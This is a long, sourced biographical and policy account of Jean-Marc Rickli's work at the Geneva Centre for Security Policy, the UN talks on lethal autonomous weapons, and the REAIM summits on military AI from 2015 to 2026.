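# Jean-Marc Rickli in Geneva and international forums on military AI

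## Rickli's position and the forums he works in

Jean-Marc Rickli is a Swiss scholar of international security who studies how new technologies change war. He heads Global and Emerging Risks at the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), a foundation that trains officials, hosts dialogues and does policy research. He has taken part in the United Nations talks on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) since 2015. He represents GCSP there and has not voted or negotiated for any state.

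Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) are, broadly, weapons that select and engage targets without further human intervention once someone has activated them. States have no agreed legal definition. *Towards Multilateral Policy on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blanchard and Goussac, 2025), a report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), uses a similar description but leaves out the word "lethal". Taken literally, either wording may cover defences that armed forces have used for years, such as the close-in weapon systems that fire on missiles approaching a ship. When Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic called in 2012 for a treaty against "fully autonomous weapons", they treated such defences as forerunners of the weapons they wanted to ban. How much a state would give up under a ban depends on how broadly LAWS are defined, which gives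 states a reason to delay agreeing on a definition.

### Career and current roles

Rickli holds a doctorate in international relations from Oxford. According to his GCSP staff profile, *Dr Jean-Marc Rickli*, as it appeared in June 2026, he was an assistant professor in the defence studies department of King's College London and at Khalifa University in Abu Dhabi before he took up his present posts. The profile includes no dates for any of this. He was at GCSP by 2019, when the UN's disarmament office listed him among the participants in the weapons talks as GCSP's "Head of Global Risk" (UNODA, 2019). His present title was current in 2026, since GCSP's programme page, *Global and Emerging Risks*, shows it alongside courses scheduled for May and November of that year.

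Three of his roles concern military AI. The first is his seat for GCSP in the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), where states discuss LAWS. He held it by 2019, and GCSP still listed it in June 2026.

He also co-chairs a working group on emerging security challenges in the Partnership for Peace Consortium (PfPC), a network of defence academies and security institutes. The group develops ways of teaching these subjects and tries to promote policy on them. PfPC lists Lieutenant Colonel Falk Tettweiler of the George C. Marshall Center as the other chair, but its entry gives Rickli an outdated GCSP title, so it is poor evidence of who chairs the group today. GCSP's profile also lists him as co-chair, as does IDSF's *Jean-Marc Rickli*, an undated speaker page for a digital-security forum. He founded and directs GCSP's Polymath Initiative, which links scientists with security policy. Both profiles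 list that post as current, again without a starting date. The profiles share whole sentences, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent records.

### The Geneva Centre for Security Policy

In GCSP's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), the foundation's leaders trace its origin to the 1985 Geneva summit between Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev. Switzerland afterwards set up a nine-month course for Swiss and foreign officials, and turned it into a foundation in 1995. In 1996 Switzerland joined the Partnership for Peace, NATO's programme for cooperation with non-member states, and GCSP became a Swiss contribution to it, according to GCSP's *About Us*.

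The foundation's income in 2025 was about 16.3 million Swiss francs. Roughly a quarter of its annual funding comes from third parties, which in recent years have included the governments of China, the United States, Britain, Japan and the Netherlands, the European Union, the Saudi foreign ministry and private donors. The Swiss Confederation is the main backer. According to the Swiss foreign ministry's *The Geneva Centres* (FDFA, 2026), Parliament sets a credit for GCSP and two sister centres every four years. The ministry also gives the centres "strategic guidance" to promote Switzerland's own interests in peace and security policy.

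GCSP describes itself as independent and impartial, a claim that needs to be read with its funding in mind. It does not speak for the Swiss delegation in the weapons talks, but it advises the Swiss Armed Forces on defence innovation. According to IDSF, Rickli also sits on an advisory board on digitalisation for the chief of the Armed Forces. None of this shows that the Swiss government decides what he says. GCSP's profile of him carries a disclaimer that its experts' opinions are their own and do not necessarily reflect the foundation's, so readers cannot assume that a statement by either Rickli or GCSP represents the other's position.

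Formally, 55 member states and the Canton of Geneva govern the foundation through a council that meets once a year and approves its accounts and strategic direction. The members include China, France, Britain, the United States, India, Ukraine and Belarus. GCSP's *Building Peace Together* (2026) does not list Russia among them, although an older, undated FDFA page included all five permanent members of the UN Security Council. GCSP therefore no longer has a formal tie to Russia, one of the main military powers in the talks.

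GCSP's council largely explains why diplomats are willing to deal with a foundation of this size. Most member states are represented on it by their ambassador in Geneva, and several representatives, including those of France, India, Italy, Japan and Switzerland, are accredited to the Conference on Disarmament, the city's standing forum for arms-control negotiations. The same missions staff the LAWS talks. Omar Zniber, who led Morocco's delegation to the GGE in 2019, and Miroslaw Broiło, who was deputy head of Poland's, both sat on the council at the end of 2025. People also move between the delegations and GCSP. Simon Cleobury was on the British delegation in 2019 and later became GCSP's head of arms control and disarmament, so Rickli is not the only person who speaks for the foundation on weapons. The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Geneva Centre for Security Policy* lists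 Cleobury as the contact person.

Teaching gives Rickli a wider circle of contacts. GCSP counts 12,521 alumni, of whom 53 per cent work for foreign governments and another 10 per cent for the Swiss government. It also hosts discreet Track 2 meetings, among people outside government, and Track 1.5 meetings, which officials join informally. Someone who runs courses and meetings there can meet a delegate before, during and after a negotiating session, but this access gives no say in what the delegate's government decides.

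### How the CCW talks work

The LAWS talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1981 treaty. Its protocols, such as those on mines and incendiary weapons, apply general rules of international humanitarian law (IHL), the law governing conduct in armed conflict, to particular weapons. In 2013 a UN special rapporteur, Christof Heyns, urged national moratoriums on "lethal autonomous robotics". The treaty's parties then agreed to discuss the subject, as Brazil and France had suggested.

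They began with informal meetings of experts in 2014, 2015 and 2016, which produced reports for the parties but involved no negotiation. At the end of 2016 the parties set up the GGE, which first met in November 2017. Its "governmental experts" are mostly diplomats, military officers and ministry lawyers who speak for their states. Any party to the CCW may take part, and states outside the treaty, international organisations and non-governmental organisations may attend.

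The GGE works by consensus, so a single party can stop the group from adopting a text. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* summarises the group's yearly reports, which show the effect of this rule. In 2017 the states agreed that IHL applies fully to LAWS. In 2018 they drew up possible principles, and in 2019 they adopted eleven, including that humans remain responsible for decisions to use weapons. They had four options for what to do next, but did not agree on any of them: a treaty, a political declaration, further work on how existing law applies, or no new legal measures.

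The round of talks that began in 2020 ended in April 2021 without a substantive report, and the chair could only issue a summary. Later in 2021 the group again failed to agree on how to record its deliberations. The report for 2022 was brief. In 2023 the states got somewhat further, agreeing that a system that cannot comply with international law must not be deployed, and that states should limit the targets, duration and scope of operations of the systems they do use. Since 2024 the group has had a new mandate to formulate elements of a possible instrument.

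Four kinds of participants speak in and around these meetings, but only state delegates can make or block a decision. Delegates speak on their government's instructions and can withhold its consent. Invited experts brief the delegates but take no part in the decision. Observer organisations may attend and speak, but their objections do not prevent consensus. Side-event hosts hold separate sessions, usually over lunch, and choose the speakers; what is said there enters the negotiation only if a delegate takes it up. In March 2025, for example, SIPRI held a side event on bias in autonomous weapons with speakers from Panama, Pakistan, Britain and the International Committee of the Red Cross.

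Rickli attended the informal meeting of 2015 as an invited expert and has also represented an observer organisation. In 2019, UNODA recorded him as "Head of Delegation" for GCSP, whose two-member delegation was listed under "Other Entities" with universities and research institutes. Switzerland had its own delegation under its ambassador to the Conference on Disarmament, and Rickli was not on it. An older biography published by PubAffairs Bruxelles calls him an expert on autonomous weapons "for the United Nations", but the participant list does not support that, at least for 2019, when he attended for GCSP. UNODA names several organisers of side events for 2025, and GCSP is not among them.

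An observer's place is also less secure than a delegate's. Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that monitors the talks, reports that some states have blocked observers from past CCW meetings and refused to confirm the rules of procedure. Chairs can partly offset this by hearing observers separately. The present chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, did so online in January 2026, as Acheson (2026) describes in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*.

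Rickli has briefed states elsewhere in the same capacity. According to the OSCE's *Plenary Meeting*, he presented on the responsible military use of new technologies to the Forum for Security Co-operation, a body of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe. The agenda also included Russia's war against Ukraine, which suggests the meeting took place in 2022 or later.

### REAIM, binding rules and norms

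The Netherlands and South Korea started the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), held in 2023, 2024 and 2026, outside the UN. The summits cover military AI as a whole, including software that does not fire weapons, whereas the GGE's mandate covers only lethal autonomous systems. REAIM texts are not treaties, and states can choose whether to endorse them, so the organisers do not need consensus among all the CCW's parties. However, Blanchard and Goussac point out that Russia was not invited to the first two summits, and they judge the results of such initiatives too general to have much normative effect. The CCW includes the major military powers, but any one of them can block an agreement.

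When states choose a forum, they also choose between binding rules and norms. Binding rules are treaty obligations, such as those in the CCW's Protocol IV on blinding laser weapons. A state that joins the protocol takes on a legal duty and is responsible under international law if it breaches it. Norms are expectations of conduct without treaty force, such as those in the United States' political declaration on the responsible military use of AI and autonomy. A government that endorses the declaration and then departs from it may face political consequences, but it has not broken a treaty.

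The practical difference between binding and non-binding texts is easy to overstate. A protocol binds only the states that join it, so a treaty on LAWS that the main producers had not joined might constrain them less than a declaration they had signed. Non-binding texts also often repeat law that is already binding. The GGE's 2019 principles, for example, affirm that IHL applies to autonomous weapons.

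A text's legal form also does not determine how strict it is. A growing number of states favour a two-tier approach, which would prohibit LAWS that cannot be used in line with IHL and regulate the rest. Blanchard and Goussac note that a document could use this structure either to describe existing law or to create new rules. Two governments can therefore agree on which weapons are unacceptable but disagree about whether to write a treaty.

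## Advice to states on autonomous weapons and stability, 2015 to 2019

Rickli first took part in the talks on lethal autonomous weapons systems at the informal meeting of experts that the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) held in Geneva from 13 to 17 April 2015. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements to the 2015 CCW Meeting of Experts* lists his affiliation as King's College London. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP) took part separately. William Boothby spoke for it on international humanitarian law, and it ran a lunchtime session on legal reviews of weapons with the UN's disarmament office. *Perils of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Proliferation* (Chertoff 2018) mistakenly describes Rickli as "GCSP's AI expert" at the time of this meeting.

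Rickli spoke on the afternoon of Thursday 16 April, in the session on general security issues. The other speakers were Monika Chansoria of the Centre for Land Warfare Studies in Delhi and Michael Horowitz of the University of Pennsylvania. UNODA lists slides and a written text by Rickli. Chertoff cites the text as "Some Considerations of the Impact of LAWS on International Security", with a subtitle on strategic stability, non-state actors and future prospects.

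The fullest version of the argument from these years is in *Geopolitics* (Davis and Rickli, 2018), a paper for the Australian Council of Learned Academies. Nicholas Davis was then at the World Economic Forum. The reconstruction below is based on that paper and on a talk Rickli gave in Colombo in 2019, so he may have put some steps differently to the delegates in 2015, or left them out.

According to Wareham's *Report on Activities* (2015), China warned on the opening day of a 2015 meeting that autonomous weapons could upset the international strategic balance, and Canada asked how states might fit them into deterrence strategies. Wareham coordinated the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which wants a ban, and compiled her account from posted statements and colleagues' notes. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC, 2015) told the same meeting that swarms raised special concerns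 about a new arms race and global destabilisation. Two years later, Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, found that researchers had still given the effect of autonomous weapons on stability "comparably little systematic attention".

Nine states spoke after the three presentations, and three of them addressed questions to Rickli by name. China asked him to elaborate on swarming, which its delegate took to mean the massive use of such weapons "like insects in a swarm" against a country or a city. Austria asked for his views on offensive and defensive use. Greece asked whether LAWS would make it hard to trace an attack to its perpetrator. Wareham recorded the questions but none of Rickli's answers. Since the meeting involved no negotiation, the questions are the best evidence of how delegates received the talk.

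Russia's delegate made a more awkward point for Rickli, saying that the parties had agreed the year before not to consider drones in these talks. Most of the practical examples in his later papers are drones, several of them with a human pilot.

### How swarms could weaken deterrence

In Colombo, according to notes published by the Sri Lanka Army (2019), Rickli defined strategic stability as the condition in which two potential adversaries recognise that neither would gain by starting a conflict. One way to maintain it is deterrence, in which a state keeps forces strong enough to punish an attacker, so that the fear of punishment prevents an attack. The threat is credible only if enough of those forces would survive a first strike.

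Davis and Rickli begin by arguing that AI reduces the resources needed to make predictions, such as whether an image shows a particular target, which makes it easier to act on them automatically and at once. Because software is easy to copy, one person can launch and control many systems. An attacker that sends machines also risks fewer of its own people.

Davis and Rickli next describe saturation, in which a swarm overwhelms a defence by synchronising many concentrated attacks. Suppose a base can shoot down twenty drones a minute. It can stop a hundred drones that arrive evenly over five minutes, but if all hundred arrive in the same minute, eighty get through. The attacker can achieve this with better timing alone, using the same drones, and AI is supposed to provide the necessary coordination. Davis and Rickli conclude that swarms and LAWS "may reduce the supremacy of defence".

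They then extend the point from ordinary defences to nuclear forces. A nuclear state deters attack through its second strike, its ability to retaliate after an enemy has hit it first. If AI-driven tactics seemed likely to make that retaliation ineffective, a state that expected a war would do better to strike early than to wait, and deterrence would give way to pre-emption. Its rival could reason the same way, so both would have grounds to build up their forces and, in a crisis, to move quickly.

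This is the weakest step in the argument. Davis and Rickli introduce it with the words "at the extremes" and cite *Ghost Fleet*, a 2015 novel by P. W. Singer and August Cole, for the premise. They do not identify any swarm that could disarm a nuclear power.

In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (Boulanin, 2019), a SIPRI volume, Frank Sauer, a German scholar of international relations, described more concretely how autonomous weapons might weaken deterrence. Drone swarms might help an attacker find the mobile missile launchers that a state disperses for safety. Autonomous vessels such as Sea Hunter, which the US Navy was then testing, might track submarines that carry nuclear missiles. But Sauer also wrote that neither Sea Hunter nor the American swarm programme Perdix would destabilise the global nuclear order on its own, and another chapter in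 the volume treats first-strike instability as an unlikely worst case. On the evidence available in 2019, swarms could put more strain on deterrence, but the idea that pre-emption would replace it was overstated.

This objection does not affect the second part of the argument, which depends on what governments believe about swarms rather than on what swarms can do. Davis and Rickli cite the historian Lawrence Freedman, who found that governments have regularly expected some new technology to shift the odds of success decisively. A government may start a war it cannot win quickly if it overrates its own AI, or attack first if it overrates its rival's. Both errors were easy to make because the value of AI in combat was so uncertain. The SIPRI volume's executive summary supports this part of the argument by describing a nuclear state that adopts untested technology or changes its doctrine merely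 because it believes another state's AI could defeat its retaliatory forces.

Davis and Rickli also consider unintended escalation. Many AI systems are brittle, and outsiders find it hard to verify how they will behave. They cite a precedent from finance, where automated decisions played a part in the "flash crash" of 2010 and the ruin of the trading firm Knight Capital in 2012. These cases show how fast automated systems can do damage, but the likelihood of a similar chain of events between two armed forces can't be inferred from them, because it would depend on how much authority commanders had handed over to such systems.

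Rickli also wrote about the subject for other audiences. *The Impact of Autonomy and Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability* (Rickli, 2018) appeared in the July/August issue of the magazine *UN Special*. In its notice, GCSP describes the article as covering artificial intelligence, human activities and future autonomous weapons systems.

### Whether swarms favour attack or defence

Austria's question about offensive and defensive use addressed the premise on which the rest of the argument depends, that swarms favour the attacker. Davis and Rickli grant that both sides can use swarms, but do not explain why the attacker should gain more. A defender could use its own cheap drones to intercept incoming ones, or use decoys to hide the launchers an attacker hopes to find. If swarms help both sides equally, they do not change the balance between attack and defence.

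One reason Davis and Rickli could have given is that an attacker chooses the time and place and can concentrate its machines there, while a defender has to spread its machines over every place that might be attacked. But attackers had that advantage before swarms, and cheap machines also make it more affordable to defend many places. The outcome depends on how much it costs to add one more attacking drone compared with stopping it. Davis and Rickli make no such comparison for physical swarms, though they do for cyberspace, where they say that adding a target costs an attacker almost nothing and that new attacks are cheaper to engineer than countermeasures.

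Davis and Rickli give two examples of swarming. In October 2016 the US Department of Defense had 103 Perdix micro-drones deal with four objectives autonomously. In May 2018 the Chinese company EHang flew 1,374 drones over the city wall of Xi'an, a record at the time. These flights showed that large numbers of drones can move together, but in Davis and Rickli's description, nobody was trying to shoot them down.

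Rickli's own account of how autonomy developed also partly supports the opposite view. He told the Colombo audience that defensive systems acquired high levels of autonomy first, and that by the mid-1980s many had full authority to find and fire on targets without a human in the loop. Offensive systems followed, such as Israel's Harpy, a munition that circles over an area until it detects an air-defence radar and then attacks it. At the end of the talk, he said he expected a "likely shift in the offense-defense balance" and a more conflictual world. The Army's notes do not give the direction of the shift, although the rest of the talk suggests he meant towards attack.

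Combat evidence was limited at the time. Rickli's main wartime case was the battle for Mosul in 2017, where the so-called Islamic State (ISIS) dropped 40 mm grenades from commercial drones. Davis and Rickli repeat an allegation that these attacks killed up to 30 Iraqi soldiers a week, and state that the drones did not rely on AI. In Colombo, Rickli quoted the head of US special operations, General Ray Thomas, who said up to 70 drones had flown within 24 hours and nearly halted the Iraqi effort. Mosul therefore supports the claim about large numbers of cheap drones, but it did not test autonomous swarms, and ISIS still lost the city.

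The war in Ukraine has since involved far more drones. Small drones help the defender by making it dangerous for either army to mass troops for an assault, while waves of long-range drones help the attacker by straining air defences. Most of these drones have been flown by pilots or followed set routes, so the war is still only an indirect test of what Rickli told states in 2015. But it is evidence against any general rule that cheap drones favour attack.

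Rickli's 2018 argument concerned the threat to nuclear forces from an enemy's conventional weapons. Garcia (2025), in *AI in military decision-making*, instead names the integration of AI into nuclear command, control and communications, the systems a state uses to warn of attack and control its own arsenal, as the most serious long-term risk. The two dangers could reinforce each other, since a government that fears a sudden swarm attack has more reason to automate its response.

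### Acquisition by non-state groups

The claim about armed groups was better received in 2015. According to Chertoff, Rickli warned the meeting that LAWS would be valuable to non-state actors, who might use them for indiscriminate violence and terrorism. Iraq's delegate then reported that ISIS had bought armed drones on the black market, and asked how states could keep such weapons from terrorists. Jordan supported Iraq, and Sierra Leone raised the same worry. Two weeks before the meeting, *Counter-Swarm* (2015), from the Washington think tank CNAS, had similarly observed that commercial firms were driving the technology behind swarms and that non-state groups might embrace it more eagerly than the United States.

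Davis and Rickli argue that military AI appeals to non-state groups because it is cheap and easy to obtain. Researchers often publish their algorithms, anyone can rent computing power, and a group can convert a commercial drone into a weapon. Davis and Rickli do not expect these groups to overtake states, which have more data and more skilled people. They compare the technology to the improvised bombs used in Iraq and Afghanistan, which were cheap but forced much richer armies to spend heavily on protection.

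They also argue that groups that value deniability over predictability are the most likely to adopt autonomous weapons early. An army wants to know what a weapon will do before fielding it, while a terrorist group may not care. This nearly answers Greece's question about tracing an attack, but their reason is that the decisions of many machine-learning systems are hard to reconstruct. Even if investigators couldn't learn why a drone chose its target, they might still find out who launched it from its parts, flight path or intercepted communications.

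In Colombo, Rickli extended the idea to what he called cyber swarms. His example was Mirai, a network of hijacked household devices that college students built to gain an advantage in the computer game Minecraft. It infected 65,000 devices in its first 20 hours and grew to as many as 600,000. One attack on Dyn, a company that translates website names into numerical addresses, disrupted internet connections across the United States and parts of Europe. Mirai is good evidence that a few people can control large numbers of machines, but weaker evidence about weapons, because hijackers can take over cameras without paying for them, while someone has to buy, arm and transport every drone.

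Trisha Ray, writing for the Observer Research Foundation in India, argued that high costs and a lack of skilled people kept LAWS out of reach of most states, let alone armed groups, although she could imagine that changing. Chertoff, who had been a young fellow at GCSP in spring 2018, argued that a group might find blueprints for an autonomous drone online but still lack the practical experience to make one work. ISIS did produce chemical weapons, but only after Iraqi militants had worked on them for nearly two decades. Chertoff concluded that such groups would find it easier to get finished systems from outside than to build their own.

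Rickli therefore proposed that states add lethal autonomous weapons systems and their critical components to the control lists of the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose members agree on sensitive goods and require exporters to obtain a licence for them. He also warned against loose drafting. A 2013 amendment on surveillance software was so broad that it threatened legitimate security research, and members did not narrow it until 2017.

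Whether export controls would work depends on how groups obtain their weapons. Licences can slow groups that need complete military systems, but controls on those systems will miss much of the trade if groups can get most of what they want by adapting civilian drones, as Davis and Rickli's examples suggest. Chertoff conceded that controls on purely digital weapons would probably fail, because anyone who comes under attack can copy the code. Mirai is one such weapon. Chertoff thanked Rickli for comments on the paper, but this does not show that Rickli endorsed Chertoff's proposal.

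### What Rickli recommended

Rickli's clearest policy advice from these years is in the paper he co-wrote with Davis, which addresses Australia and New Zealand. They called for more international cooperation and for "new norms around autonomous weapons systems". They thought it "highly doubtful" that states would ever conclude a major treaty banning the development of lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), because governments' interests in military AI had diverged too far and many saw autonomy as a silver bullet. This forecast of what states would accept doesn't show whether Rickli would have welcomed a ban if one had been achievable.

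They also suggested that governments reconsider how openly researchers share AI techniques and data. Low- to medium-resolution satellite images, for example, help farmers and urban planners, but sharper and more frequent images could help states or armed groups track and target people in regions with border disputes or refugee flows. They wanted technology companies to help make rules, since private firms were doing and funding most AI research. These measures address the spread of AI to armed groups more directly than they address the fear of a first strike.

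Norms can only modestly ease the fear of a disarming attack, because a government with that fear needs some assurance about what its rival can do, and Davis and Rickli themselves describe verifying AI systems as extremely challenging. Contributors to the SIPRI volume proposed steps that do not require inspecting algorithms: pledges not to use nuclear weapons first, lower alert levels for nuclear forces, and binding agreements to keep humans in control of launch decisions. These steps would leave swarms unregulated, but lower alert levels would give leaders more time to find out whether an attack was real.

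## REAIM summits, expert meetings and GCSP courses, 2022 to 2026

Davis and Rickli had called for new norms on autonomous weapons in 2018. By 2022 the US Department of Defense, NATO and the European Union had all issued principles or guidelines for military AI in general, and the GGE had eleven of its own for LAWS. The terms responsibility, equitability, traceability, reliability, governability and lawfulness recurred in these documents. GCSP's *The Geneva Process on AI Principles* calls the principles "few, vague, and heterogenous" and describes the process as an effort to clarify what they mean, how armed forces can apply them and what their legal implications are.

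Traceability shows why this was needed. An engineer might think it is enough to log the data and software version behind each output. But a lawyer investigating a strike on civilians would want to know why the system marked a particular building as a target, and the log may not show that. Two states could therefore both endorse traceability and still buy systems that differ greatly in what an investigator could learn from them.

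GCSP held two workshops on such problems in 2022. On 13 and 14 June, legal experts met representatives of NATO, the EU, the International Committee of the Red Cross and several states to identify where the principles relate to existing international law. On 29 and 30 November, twenty-five technical experts worked through use cases to see how armed forces could apply the principles when designing, developing and using a system. In December, GCSP and the Swiss mission discussed the results at a working breakfast at NATO. The deputy head of the Dutch mission to NATO was one of the contributors, and the Netherlands hosted the first REAIM summit two months later.

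GCSP also planned to cover ethical and military perspectives, but it lists separate workshops only for the legal and technical ones. The main publication was a series of nine articles in *Articles of War*, a blog on the law of armed conflict. Tobias Vestner, who directs GCSP's research and policy advice, wrote or co-wrote three of them. Rickli appears in GCSP's account of the Geneva Process only as a panel speaker in The Hague, so there is no good reason to credit the process to him.

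### The Hague, 2023

The first REAIM summit took place in The Hague on 15 and 16 February 2023, with about 2,000 delegates from governments, companies, universities and civil society. Rickli spoke in two sessions. One was GCSP's panel, "Swarming and the Future of Warfare: Feasibility, Impacts, Governance", which covered the same subject as his 2015 talk in Geneva. The other speakers on that panel included Vestner, the drone analyst Zachary Kallenborn and two fellows from Rickli's Polymath Initiative.

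The S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies (RSIS) in Singapore ran the other session at the same summit, a panel on AI in defence innovation. Rickli and the other panellists compared how military AI and its governance were developing in different regions, then led a workshop where officials from several countries discussed how to govern the technology. The organisers' accounts of the two sessions list the subjects and speakers but don't include what Rickli said.

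The governments' joint Call to Action had 25 points. Courthouse News reported that it committed them to keeping humans "responsible and accountable for decisions when using AI in the military domain" and to sharing good practice. According to Reuters' *US, China, other nations urge ‘responsible’ use of military artificial intelligence*, critics objected that the text had no legal force and did not deal with AI-guided drones, which were close to the subject of GCSP's panel. REAIM (2023) also invited companies, academics and civil society to contribute to the multilateral discussions. This gave organisations such as GCSP a recognised place in the process, though no say over the text.

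Reports differ on how many states endorsed the 2023 text. Reuters counted more than 60 on the day. A month later, Vestner and François-Blouin, in *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit*, counted 57, including China and every other permanent member of the UN Security Council except Russia. Their figure is better because it is exact and agrees with a later RSIS count of "more than 50". Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, a Reuters story from 2026, leaves China out of the endorsers of both the 2023 and 2024 texts, which is correct only for 2024.

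### Seoul, 2024

At the second summit, in Seoul in September 2024, Rickli's topic changed from swarms to the combination of AI with synthetic biology and neurotechnology. GCSP organised the session with the George C. Marshall Center, where his co-chair in the Partnership for Peace Consortium's working group is based. Rickli moderated it, according to GCSP's *Summary Report for Breakout Session Organizers* (2025). All four panellists had ties to GCSP: Simon Cleobury, its head of arms control, and three Polymath fellows, the biologist Kate Adamala, the computer scientist Barry O'Sullivan and the neural engineer Renaud Jolivet.

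The panel's most direct warning was that AI tools that predict how organisms will behave, together with new methods of engineering them, reduce the expertise needed to make a dangerous pathogen. Even a clumsy attempt could do great harm, because a pathogen can keep evolving after release. The panel also worried that attackers might hack neurotechnology that records or alters brain activity, but thought it too early to regulate such devices. It suggested a large shared research centre modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory.

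The panel argued that traditional disarmament treaties fit these technologies badly because the technologies help people make weapons but are not weapons themselves. It proposed regular scientific reviews within existing treaties, such as the Biological Weapons Convention, or a group of scientific experts to advise states. It also claimed that arms control lacked dedicated platforms for discussing AI, neurotechnology and synthetic biology. This was overstated for AI, given the GGE's work on autonomous weapons. The claim is stronger for combinations of AI and biology, which the GGE's mandate does not cover.

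GCSP's summary does not attribute these arguments to individual speakers, and Rickli was the moderator, so they are better read as the panel's views than as his. The summary records only one point from the audience, that governance systems need to work. After his 2015 talk, delegates had put questions to him by name. The summit panel had a wider subject and a more varied audience than that talk, but there is less evidence that any delegation engaged with it.

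The summit's outcome text, the Blueprint for Action (REAIM, 2024), set out twenty points. The endorsing states agreed that responsibility can never pass to machines and that humans must keep control of actions critical to decisions on using nuclear weapons. They also stressed the need to prevent AI from contributing to the spread of weapons of mass destruction. That passage overlaps with the concerns of GCSP's panel, but the panel is unlikely to have prompted it. South Korea drew on five regional consultations held earlier that year, according to Afina's report for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance*.

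More than 60 states, including the United States, endorsed the Blueprint, but China did not. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit* (2024) reports that India and Israel attended but also declined to sign, and that the organisers excluded Russia over its invasion of Ukraine.

### A Coruña, 2026

The third summit was held in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026. The programme that REAIM (2026) issued three days beforehand lists Rickli and the political scientist Denise Garcia as moderators of a 40-minute roundtable on agentic AI (systems that pursue goals and take actions with little supervision). His GCSP colleague Tobias Knappe was one of five speakers. SIPRI confirms that the session took place but does not mention Rickli, and GCSP's *The Polymath Initiative* lists it as one of the initiative's own panels. He therefore very likely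 moderated it, though the direct evidence is a programme issued before the event.

This panel included more people from outside GCSP than the one in Seoul. Vincent Boulanin of SIPRI, for instance, examined whether agentic AI poses fundamentally new dangers to international security. He had edited the 2019 SIPRI volume on AI and nuclear risk, for which Rickli wrote a chapter.

Defence and foreign ministry officials, not Rickli, represented Switzerland at the summit, according to the Swiss State Secretariat for Security Policy's *Deputy State Secretary for Security Policy attends Summit on Responsible Use* (2026). Vestner and Cleobury (2026) also commented on the summit for GCSP, previewing it in *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)* the day before it opened.

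Pathways to Action, the REAIM outcome text, declared that it was time to put the principles of the first two summits into practice, much as the Geneva Process had tried to do in 2022. Its measures include risk assessments, robust testing, training for personnel and clear chains of command. States would share information about their national oversight only "where consistent with national security", so each government would decide how much to disclose.

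The published totals differ mainly because states could sign later. Dawn reported that 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the text on the day. Three weeks later the total was 40, according to RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026). By July the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) listed 45, including Switzerland. France, Britain and Pakistan were the only nuclear-armed states among them. The United States, China, Russia, India and Israel were not on the list.

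Delegates told Waldersee (2026), in *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, that tension between the United States and its European allies made some governments hesitant to sign joint agreements. The declaration left out three of the five main recommendations of the Global Commission on REAIM, an expert body that the Dutch government launched at the first summit. One was a binding agreement to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. RSIS attributes this omission to nuclear-armed states' unwillingness to accept conditions on their arsenals. This explanation is plausible for a binding agreement, but the United States had endorsed the softer wording on nuclear weapons in Seoul only seventeen months earlier.

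### Courses, fellowships and side events

GCSP trained 1,960 people from more than 130 countries in 2025, across 85 seminars and workshops on all subjects. It does not publish a figure for Rickli's share. The clearest record of his teaching is an undated GCSP brochure, *Disruptive Technologies and Geopolitics*, which names him as course director. The course covered the history of technology's effects on security, the nature of contemporary war and how to tell a disruptive technology from a merely new one. GCSP aimed it at officials, journalists, engineers and people in the defence industry, and arranged the dates and place to suit each client. The brochure lists about half as many GCSP alumni as there were in 2025, so it is probably several years old.

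GCSP's *Looking at the Edge* describes a more recent course in Rickli's field. The course covers AI, cyber security, space and environmental resources, and teaches participants to anticipate risks and communicate in a crisis. GCSP set 13 October 2026 as the application deadline for that year's edition. Its description does not name the course's director, so it is unclear whether Rickli runs it. His colleague Nayef Al-Rodhan held a course on a similar subject, "Transformative Technologies and the Future of Global Security", online over two days in October 2025.

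Rickli's Polymath Initiative, which GCSP launched in May 2021, has the narrower purpose of training scientists as "translators" between laboratories and policymakers. Fellows spend their first year in GCSP's courses and workshops, and in their second they can write for its publications. The Didier and Martine Primat Foundation has paid for fellowships since the start. For 2025 to 2027, the Long-Term Future Fund, an effective altruism grant-maker, pays for two more, bringing the number of fellows to four.

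The initiative has also hosted workshops at Geneva's annual science diplomacy week since 2022. According to GCSP, Rickli's team organised one there in 2025 on lethal autonomous weapons. This workshop is the closest documented event to a GGE side event, but it was not part of a GGE session. GCSP lists no GGE side event among the initiative's activities, and there is no documented case of Rickli hosting or addressing one between 2022 and 2026.

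### Evidence that the meetings changed policy

Two months after the A Coruña summit, Rickli and Knappe published *The International Security and Military Implications of Agentic AI* (2026). They note that the GGE has struggled to reach agreement, but think that it and REAIM can still build knowledge and confidence, establish shared terminology and norms, and help reduce risks.

Some evidence supports the claim about terminology. The Seoul text, which more than 60 states endorsed, includes in some form responsibility, reliability and traceability, three terms GCSP had found in American and NATO documents in 2022. But governments had chosen these words before GCSP held its workshops. The workshops could help officials interpret them, which is useful but hard to detect in a diplomatic text.

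Contacts are easier to document. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once directed the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, spoke at a plenary session in A Coruña and commented on drafts of Rickli and Knappe's paper. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist and former Polymath fellow, also commented on the drafts. These exchanges may well have improved the paper, but they are clearer evidence of contact among experts than of contact with the officials who decide policy.

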